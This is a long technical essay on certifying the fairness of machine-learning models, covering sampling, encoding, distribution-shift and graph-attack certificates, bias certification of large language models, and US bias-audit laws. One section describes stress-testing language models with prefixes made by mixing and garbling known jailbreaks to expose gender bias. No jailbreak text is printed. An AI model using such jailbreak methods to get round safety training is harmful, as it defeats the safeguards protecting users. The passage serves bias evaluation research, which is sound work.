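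VeriFair settled all 39 of FairSquare's problems in under 200 seconds each, with an error probability of at most one in ten billion. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so its running time depends on the classifier's speed and not on its internal structure. Bastani and colleagues also tested it on a network that recognises sketches of dogs, which had about 16 million parameters when combined with the networks that generated the sketches. They checked whether the network recognised dogs drawn outside the United States at least 85% as often as dogs drawn inside it. After about ten minutes and 28,000 sketches, VeriFair found that it did not. The true ratio was about 59%. When the researchers set the threshold at 59%, almost exactly the true value, VeriFair still had no answer after 96 hours.

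Sampling works well here because a rare failure barely changes an average. Bastani and colleagues say their method can't verify robustness, because even one rare failure refutes a claim of robustness.

The one-in-ten-billion figure covers only the chance that the random samples were unrepresentative. The sketches came from two generative networks, one trained on American drawings and the other on foreign drawings. If the second network drew dogs less well, some of the measured gap would come from the generator rather than the classifier. Bastani and colleagues suggest that VeriFair could run on real people as they arrive when there is no population model, but an unfair classifier would then make decisions about people before VeriFair detected the unfairness.

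Small groups increase ε more than a large number of groups does. With 100 groups of 1,000 people each, 95% confidence in all the rates at once requires an ε of 0.064, not much more than for two groups. For a group of 50 people, ε would be 0.29. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) warns about this uncertainty in very small subgroups and recommends confidence intervals instead of single estimates.

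If nobody lists the groups in advance, an auditor has to search for the group the model treats worst. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proves that this search is equivalent to a standard learning problem, weak agnostic learning, which is computationally hard in the worst case.

### A limit for every classifier

FairSquare and VeriFair check a single finished model, while *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) bounds the gap in outcomes between groups for models that haven't been trained yet. As in Ruoss and colleagues' method for individual fairness, a data producer turns each record into a code, and data consumers train classifiers on the codes. In *FARE*, the producer allows only a small number of codes, so many people share each one.

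In the lender's data, a consumer who sees exact base scores and wants to favour the first group could approve only people who score above 0.8, which would be 20% of the first group and nobody in the second. If the producer replaces every score with one of two codes, "below 0.5" or "at least 0.5", the consumer can no longer pick out the people above 0.8, and the largest possible gap is 12.5 points.

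In general, let p₀(i) and p₁(i) be the shares of the two groups that receive code i. The worst classifier approves exactly the codes that are more common in one group, so for every classifier

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_0(i) - p_1(i)|.$$

The producer has to estimate these shares from data, and FARE does so in steps:

1. A decision tree sorts people into k cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same code. One cell in an income dataset contains everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. Training rewards cells that predict income but contain both sexes in similar proportions.
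2. The training data give a confidence bound on each group's share of the population.
3. For each cell, separate validation data give a confidence bound on how far one group can dominate it.
4. A third set of data shows how common each cell is, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the average over all cells.

The error probabilities add up to 5%, so the final bound holds with 95% confidence.

On a health dataset, one classifier trained on the codes had an accuracy of 79.3% and an observed gap of 26.2 points. The certified upper limit on the gap was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same codes, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below 39.1 points. The best accuracy with FARE was at most 1.5 points lower than without any fairness measures.

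Researchers usually tested earlier methods by training a network to predict each person's group from the codes, and treated the codes as fair if the network failed. This test can't give an upper bound on the gap in outcomes between groups, because a better network might succeed. Attacks on robust classifiers have the same limitation.

FARE's bound can be loose when the codes keep a lot of information. On one medical prediction task, the classifier's observed gap was at most 20 points, but the certified limit was 73. The bound may be less loose than this suggests, because the certificate also covers a consumer who discriminates on purpose. On three other tasks with observed gaps of at most 5 points, the certified limit was 12. The guarantee also requires consumers to use only the codes. A lender that combined them with its own records could discriminate as before.

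### When the population changes

All these guarantees assume that future applicants resemble the population model or the sample. Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, let the population change by a limited amount. If P is the current population, their certificate is an upper bound on

$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{loss}] \quad \text{subject to } H(P,Q) \le \rho \text{ and equal base rates in } Q.$$

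H is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with nothing in common. Base rates are equal when the true outcome is equally common in every group. For a lender, this would mean that every group repays equally often. The certificate therefore bounds how badly the model could perform in a nearby population with equal base rates.

The simpler version, called sensitive shifting, assumes that only the proportions of the subpopulations change. With two groups and two outcomes there are four subpopulations, such as women who would repay. The model's average loss in each one stays fixed, and an optimiser finds the mix of the four that gives the highest overall loss. The bound is exact, but it assumes that women who would repay next year look like women who would repay now, an assumption that could fail in a recession.

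A more general version also lets people within each subpopulation change, but its bounds are looser. Kang and colleagues compared both versions with 30,000 randomly generated populations for each dataset. Both work for models of any size because they use only the model's average loss in each subpopulation and, in the general version, how much that loss varies. In both versions someone has to choose ρ, and past data can't show that next year's population will stay within it. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) also audits group fairness under shifts, but measures the shifts with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far people's features move.

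The certificate may not exist when ρ is too small. If the lender's two groups are equally large and repay at rates of 50% and 37.5%, the nearest population with equal base rates is at a Hellinger distance of about 0.045, so no such population lies within any smaller ρ and there is nothing to certify.

For a larger ρ, the lender that ignores g gets a perfect certificate under sensitive shifting, because it approves exactly the people who would repay and so has zero error in all four subpopulations and in every mix of them. Its approval rates still differ by 12.5 points between the groups in the actual population. Kang and colleagues prove that if the error is at most ε for each group and outcome in Q, the demographic parity gap in Q is also at most ε. That result concerns the hypothetical population Q, and it requires an error bound for every subpopulation, which a bound on the overall loss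 doesn't provide.

### Attacks on fairness

Someone may also change the population on purpose. *Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers networks that classify people partly by their links to others. In a bail dataset, for instance, links join defendants with similar profiles. An attacker who adds false links could make the decisions favour one nationality.

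The ELEGANT method applies randomized smoothing to the yes-or-no question of whether the gap between groups across the whole test set is below a threshold η. It adds Gaussian noise to the records of the people an attacker might target and randomly adds or removes some of their links. If the gap is below η in most noisy copies, the smoothing theorem gives how much an attacker can change the records without reversing that majority. A similar calculation gives how many links the attacker can change without reversing it.

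This theorem covers the majority answer, but each person in the dataset still needs a decision. ELEGANT therefore collects a set of predictions from each of many noisy copies and uses the set with the smallest gap. If N sets qualify, the probability that the smallest gap exceeds η is below 0.5ᴺ. Comparing the sets on demographic parity requires only the predictions and each person's group, but comparing them on equal opportunity also requires the true outcomes, which a deployed system wouldn't yet have.

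Across three datasets and three network designs, ELEGANT certified between 89.5% and 99.3% of randomly drawn test sets, and accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points. But a certificate doesn't show that a model is fair. In the tests with real attacks, Dong and colleagues set the limit η 50% above the ordinary network's gap before any attack. For a network with a gap of 20 points, the certificate would guarantee only that an attacker can't push the gap past 30 points.

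### Certificate or careful audit?

For one finished model and a random sample of real people, a statistical certificate and a careful audit are the same thing, so the bound of 12.4 points above could be called either. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses both terms. In one example, it gives lower bounds on how often a model's prediction ranges contain the true value in each of 1,275 overlapping subgroups, with 95% confidence that all the bounds hold together. The paper's method uses data instead of an assumed population, but its bounds come from the bootstrap, which resamples the same data many times. They are therefore only approximately valid for a limited sample, whereas VeriFair's hold at every sample size.

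A certificate can also cover cases that no auditor could observe. FARE's bound applies to classifiers that nobody has trained, the bound of Kang and colleagues to hypothetical populations, and ELEGANT's to attacks that nobody has tried. An auditor could test thousands of examples of each and still miss the worst one. A robustness proof has the same advantage over an attack, and this seems a better reason than the confidence level for using the separate word "certificate".

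*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model as fair if the confidence interval for the gap in outcomes between groups contains zero. Under this rule, a small sample makes it easier to pass. With 100 people per group and an observed gap of 0.10, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval from about −0.20 to 0.40, so the model passes. With 100,000 per group and an observed gap of 0.03, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.04, so the model fails. The paper calculates its intervals differently, but they also widen as samples shrink. Certifying an upper bound on the gap has the opposite effect, because a company with little data can only show that the gap is below some high value.

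Audits and statistical certificates also depend on who supplies the data and the model. Yadav and colleagues point out that an outside audit needs a reference dataset and an auditor whom everyone trusts, and that a company could pass the audit with one model and use another on its customers. Their cryptographic commitment would expose the swap, but they built it for certificates about individual customers. For a group certificate, someone would still have to check that the sample represents the people the company will use the model on.

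## Whether a fairness certificate delivers what a robustness certificate does

Verifiers, random noise and sampling can all produce certificates of fairness. For those certificates to be worth as much as robustness certificates, five premises have to hold:

1. People can write the fairness property down precisely and agree on it.
2. The formal property captures what worries people about unfair decisions.
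3. A model can have all the wanted fairness properties at once.
4. Proofs are possible for the systems that companies use.
5. A certificate informs the people who rely on it and does not mislead them.

Robustness certificates have limits too. They don't cover small rotations, and they can certify a wrong prediction. A fairness certificate only has to match these limited guarantees to deliver what a robustness certificate does.

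### Agreeing on who is similar

A verifier needs an exact rule for who counts as similar, and choosing the rule is a moral judgement. One rule that Ruoss and colleagues tested compares law students by their rank within their own racial group. Someone who thinks grades mean the same thing in every group would compare grades directly. Both rules are precise enough for a verifier, but a model that selects students by rank within their group passes the first and fails the second.

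The share of applicants who can get a certificate also depends on the tolerance, even when the lender stays the same. Suppose the lender that ignores group membership and approves base scores of at least 0.5 has applicants whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If people within 0.02 of each other count as similar, 96% of applicants can get a certificate. If the tolerance is 0.1, only 80% can.

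Yadav and colleagues suggest that a domain expert could supply the metric. In their own certificates, they give every sensitive feature a weight of 0 and every other feature a weight of 1. This is a natural default, but few experts would choose it, because it treats a one-unit difference as equally important in all non-sensitive features.

The best reply is that an explicit rule is easier to challenge than a hidden one. A regulator can read a tolerance of four years of age and reject it, whereas a loan officer's sense of who is similar may never be discussed. Researchers have also tried to obtain metrics from people's judgements. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) proposes asking a human arbiter a limited number of questions about how similar particular people are, then learning a metric that extends the answers to everyone else.

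Learning the metric from an arbiter moves the moral judgement to the choice of arbiter, who in Ilvento's model has no explicit biases and knows the field well. It also adds statistical error. A proof would be exact for the learned metric, but that metric may differ from the arbiter's view on pairs of people the arbiter was not asked about.

So the first premise is half true. People can write the property down, but they may never agree on it.

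### What changing an attribute misses

Dependency fairness avoids most of this dispute because it compares only people who match on everything except the sensitive attribute, but it can miss serious unfairness. Suppose a lender never sees an applicant's group, refuses everyone from one postcode and approves everyone else. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other live in that postcode, the lender approves 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. It still satisfies dependency fairness for every possible applicant, because changing the recorded group never changes a decision.

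An auditor can mark the postcode as sensitive too, as Urban and colleagues allow. That works only for proxies the auditor has thought of, and several harmless-looking features can together act as a proxy. Zhang and Sun list correlation between sensitive and other features as one of the main difficulties in enforcing individual fairness.

Automated hiring has the same problem. Researchers often test language models by putting names associated with different groups on the same CV. *PopResume* (2026) points out that this test can reveal a disparity but not its causal path. Swapping names also breaks the real relationships between group membership and the rest of the CV. *PopResume* instead uses CVs that preserve those relationships and a causal model that separates the paths. One path might run through education and another directly from the name.

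Causal models are a good way to handle proxies, but a certificate of counterfactual fairness is only as reliable as the causal model behind it, and data alone may not be enough to tell whether that model is right.

Mangal and colleagues treat robustness to faint noise as a minimum requirement, but dependency fairness can't serve as one. If the earlier lender corrected one group's base scores for workplace discrimination, it would approve an applicant from that group with a base score of 0.44 and refuse an applicant from the other group with the same score. That lender satisfies counterfactual fairness but fails dependency fairness. A company could therefore lose a certificate that it would have kept if it hadn't corrected for past discrimination.

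### Criteria that cannot all hold

Some group criteria conflict even more directly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, studied tools that predict reoffending and showed that their error rates obey a simple identity. For a lender, it reads

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}.$$

Here p is the share of a group who would repay, and PPV is the share of approved applicants who repay. TPR is the share of repayers who get a loan, and FPR is the share of defaulters who get one. If p differs between two groups, they can't have the same PPV, TPR and FPR unless the lender approves nobody who would default or nobody who would repay.

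Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 500 in group A and 200 in group B would repay. The lender approves 80% of the applicants who would repay in each group. The table shows two ways of treating group B.

| | Group A | Group B, approvals equally reliable | Group B, error rates equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Defaulters approved | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 | 160 of 800 |
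| Share of approved applicants who repay (PPV) | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Share of defaulters approved (FPR) | 20% | 5% | 20% |

If approved applicants default at the same rate in both groups, applicants who would default are four times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B. If the error rates are equal instead, half of the approved applicants in group B default, compared with a fifth in group A.

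Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They wanted a score of 70% to mean a 70% chance of repayment in both groups, repayers to have the same average score in both groups, and defaulters to as well. All three conditions can hold only if the groups repay equally often or the score predicts repayment perfectly, as the earlier lender with equal error rates did. They also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only if one of these exceptions approximately applies.

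A modest tolerance doesn't remove the conflict. If the lender in the table may approve 15% of defaulters in group B instead of 20%, the share of that group's approved applicants who repay (the PPV) rises only from 50% to 57%. The conflict remains even for a model that ignores its inputs, since a lender that approves everyone has a PPV of 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

An auditor can still certify any one of these criteria, for example by proving with 95% confidence that error rates differ by at most five points, and report the gap in PPV alongside it. The theorems also don't apply to dependency fairness, which doesn't involve true outcomes. But when groups repay at different rates, no better verifier or larger network can make it possible to certify all the criteria together unless prediction becomes perfect. Someone has to choose among the criteria because their definitions conflict.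 Certified robustness has reduced accuracy in practice, but nothing in its definitions makes that loss unavoidable.

### A probability in place of a proof

Most networks that researchers have proved fair have fewer than a few hundred units. Companies increasingly use large language models, which accept any text as input. There are roughly 10^10000 possible prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

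Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, introduced the first method for certifying bias in such models. They assumed that every model gives a biased response to some prompt, so they bounded how often it does so:

1. Take two prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as requests to complete a sentence about a man and about a woman in the same profession.
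2. Draw a random prefix and put it in front of both prompts.
3. Run the model on both, and let a bias detector compare the responses.
4. Repeat with 50 prefixes, and compute a range that contains the true probability of an unbiased result with 95% confidence.

What a certificate claims depends on which prefixes are used. One set consists of random tokens. Another is made by mixing and garbling well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. A third is made by adding noise to a model's internal representation of a jailbreak, which requires access to the model. The table shows results for 250 pairs of prompts about men and women, with ranges averaged over the 250 certificates.

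| Model | Unbiased with no prefix | Unbiased with one fixed jailbreak | Certified range, random prefixes | Certified range, mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

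All of these models are now old, but the GPT-4 result is still strong evidence for the method. GPT-4 looked almost free of bias in both ordinary tests, and only the mixed jailbreaks exposed a problem. On a second set of 48 pairs, about racial stereotypes, GPT-4 had a range of 93–100% even with the mixed jailbreaks. Some good scores came from refusals, because GPT-4, Claude and the Llama models often declined to answer and the detector counted this as unbiased, much as a lender that refuses everyone passes most fairness tests.

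The best possible range with 50 samples is 93–100%, so a model that gave 50 unbiased results out of 50 could still be biased up to 7% of the time. Proving a rate of at least 99.9% would take about 3,700 samples, all of them unbiased. Sampling can also miss rare failures. A bias that appears in one result in a hundred has a 61% chance of not appearing in 50. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a sample contains no harmful responses, the usual interval puts the lower bound on their probability at zero, so it can't show that the model ever produces one.

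The bias detector adds a larger uncertainty. For the prompts about gender, its results matched people's judgements in 76% of cases, so the certified range describes the detector's results more than bias itself.

Randomized smoothing for images also relies on sampling, but its certificate covers every input in a ball. The language-model result covers only an average over the chosen prefixes, so a single prefix could produce biased answers every time without contradicting it. An earlier version of the work, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), explains that the researchers did not use smoothing because the guarantee would cover only the smoothed model, and running that model would take orders of magnitude more computation.

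Later work has mostly kept the statistical approach. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for describing prompt distributions, so that others can read and change exactly what a certificate covers. They argue that sampling a model's outputs gives "the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments", because proofs that work through a network's layers scale badly and need parameters that companies keep secret.

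*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes exact bounds on the probability that a model's response to a single prompt passes a given check. It extends possible responses one token at a time, always choosing the most probable unfinished one. The total probability of the complete responses that pass is a lower bound. Adding the probability of everything still unexplored gives an upper bound.

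Suppose a model screening a CV replies "yes" with probability 60% and "no" with probability 37%, and the other 3% belongs to longer replies that the program hasn't explored. The probability of "yes" must therefore be between 60% and 63%. If the same CV with a different name gives a range of 52% to 54%, the name changes the probability of "yes" by between 6 and 11 points. This would prove unequal treatment, though only for one pair of prompts.

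Wadhwa and colleagues have not tried this comparison. They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for toxic text, insecure code and leaks of private data. They check each response separately, so a fairness test would have to combine two sets of bounds, as described above. To cover many prompts, they return to sampling.

Two other methods change how the model is used. *COFT* (2026) pulls a model's predictions towards those it would make with the sensitive attribute hidden. Its guarantee holds for each token on average, provided new inputs resemble the data used to set it up. The paper warns against mistaking such guarantees for "total immunity from bias". *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) covers models that score people's work or applications, and aims to make the effect of a bias indistinguishable from noise. It suggests loan decisions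 as one use, but noise that hides a bias of a given size would also hide equally large real differences between applicants.

The fourth premise therefore holds for small networks on tabular data and, in a weaker statistical form, for language models. Robustness certificates have the same difficulty with very large models, so fairness certificates are not much worse in this respect.

### Picking the definition that passes

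A certificate can mislead readers even when it is true. Cullen and colleagues worry that readers, even those who know something about adversarial examples, may take "certified" to mean an absolute improvement in security. "Certified fair" is even vaguer because it leaves out the definition of fairness, the sensitive attribute and the tolerance.

The version of the lender that ignores group membership satisfies dependency fairness, but the second group's approval rate is only 75% of the first's. The version that adds 0.05 to the second group's scores violates dependency fairness but raises that ratio to 87.5%. A long-standing US rule of thumb treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. Each lender could therefore truthfully claim to have passed a recognized fairness test, despite failing the one the other passed.

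Companies could choose a convenient radius for robustness too, but the research community has largely prevented this by fixing standard radii such as 8/255. Fairness research has no such standard, and the studies above use different tolerances, sensitive attributes and thresholds. Companies also have less incentive to avoid a misleading fairness certificate, because applicants bear most of the harm, whereas a company that overestimates its system's robustness exposes that system to attack.

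A certificate would mislead less if it stated these terms, the model's accuracy, and the share of inputs the proof covers. Readers could then ask whether real applicants fall among the inputs the proof does not cover.

### What bias-audit laws ask for

Laws could impose a common definition, but the main bias-audit law now in force in the United States, New York City's Local Law 144, requires measurement instead. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), by the New York City Public Advocate, describes it as the first of its kind in the country. Employers that use automated tools for employment decisions need a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. Under the city's 2023 rules, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and the employer publishes the results. The law sets no pass mark. A proof of dependency fairness would not replace this audit, because it contains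 no selection rates. If the lender above were an employer, it would have to publish the 75% even if it had a certificate.

In its client alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement from the city agency responsible and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

Colorado's 2024 law, which aimed to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, never took effect. The state repealed and replaced it on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as shifting attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

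Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reports in *A view from DC* that the new law and California's rules on automated decisions both take effect on January 1, 2027. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) lists meaningful human review among the Colorado rules' most significant obligations in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Human review is a procedural duty, so a proof about the model alone could not meet it. Crenshaw also objects that Colorado has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining them.

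Measurement has advantages for a regulator because it works on any model and reflects the people who actually applied. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 paired job applications each, far beyond what any current proof could cover. They found that hiring bias had reversed direction between older and newer models, so a result for one model is a poor guide to its successor. They also report that a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which makes screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

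But an audit of selection rates can miss a problem that a proof would detect. The lender that adds 0.05 would score better on the audit than the one that ignores group membership, and the audit would not reveal that group membership decides some of its applications. A regulator concerned about both unequal selection rates and decisions that depend on group membership would need both an audit and a proof.

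### Which parts of the robustness framing carry over

| Part of the robustness framing | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A proof about one input and everything near it | Fully | A set of similar people replaces the ball, and the same verifiers work. |
| The need to report accuracy too | Fully | A constant answer passes most fairness tests, as it passes robustness tests. |
| A guarantee tied to one model and one program | Fully | Rounding errors, bugs and a swapped model can defeat either kind of certificate. |
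| Refutation by a single counterexample | Partly | One pair of people refutes individual or dependency fairness, but no pair refutes a claim about group averages. |
| A proof for every possible input | Partly | It exists for dependency fairness in small networks. Similarity on continuous features clashes with any sharp cut-off. |
| Certificates from sampling | Partly | Smoothing works for one person under a stated metric. Group and language-model certificates cover averages. |
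| Standard settings that everyone uses | Not so far | Researchers share radii for images but have no common tolerances or thresholds for people. |
| A definition of "small change" that people can check by looking | Not at all | Who counts as similar is a moral question. |
| A minimum requirement that any good system should meet | Not at all | Correcting for past discrimination can mean failing dependency fairness. |
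| Requirements that don't contradict one another | Not at all | Equal error rates and equally reliable approvals conflict when groups repay at different rates and prediction is imperfect. |
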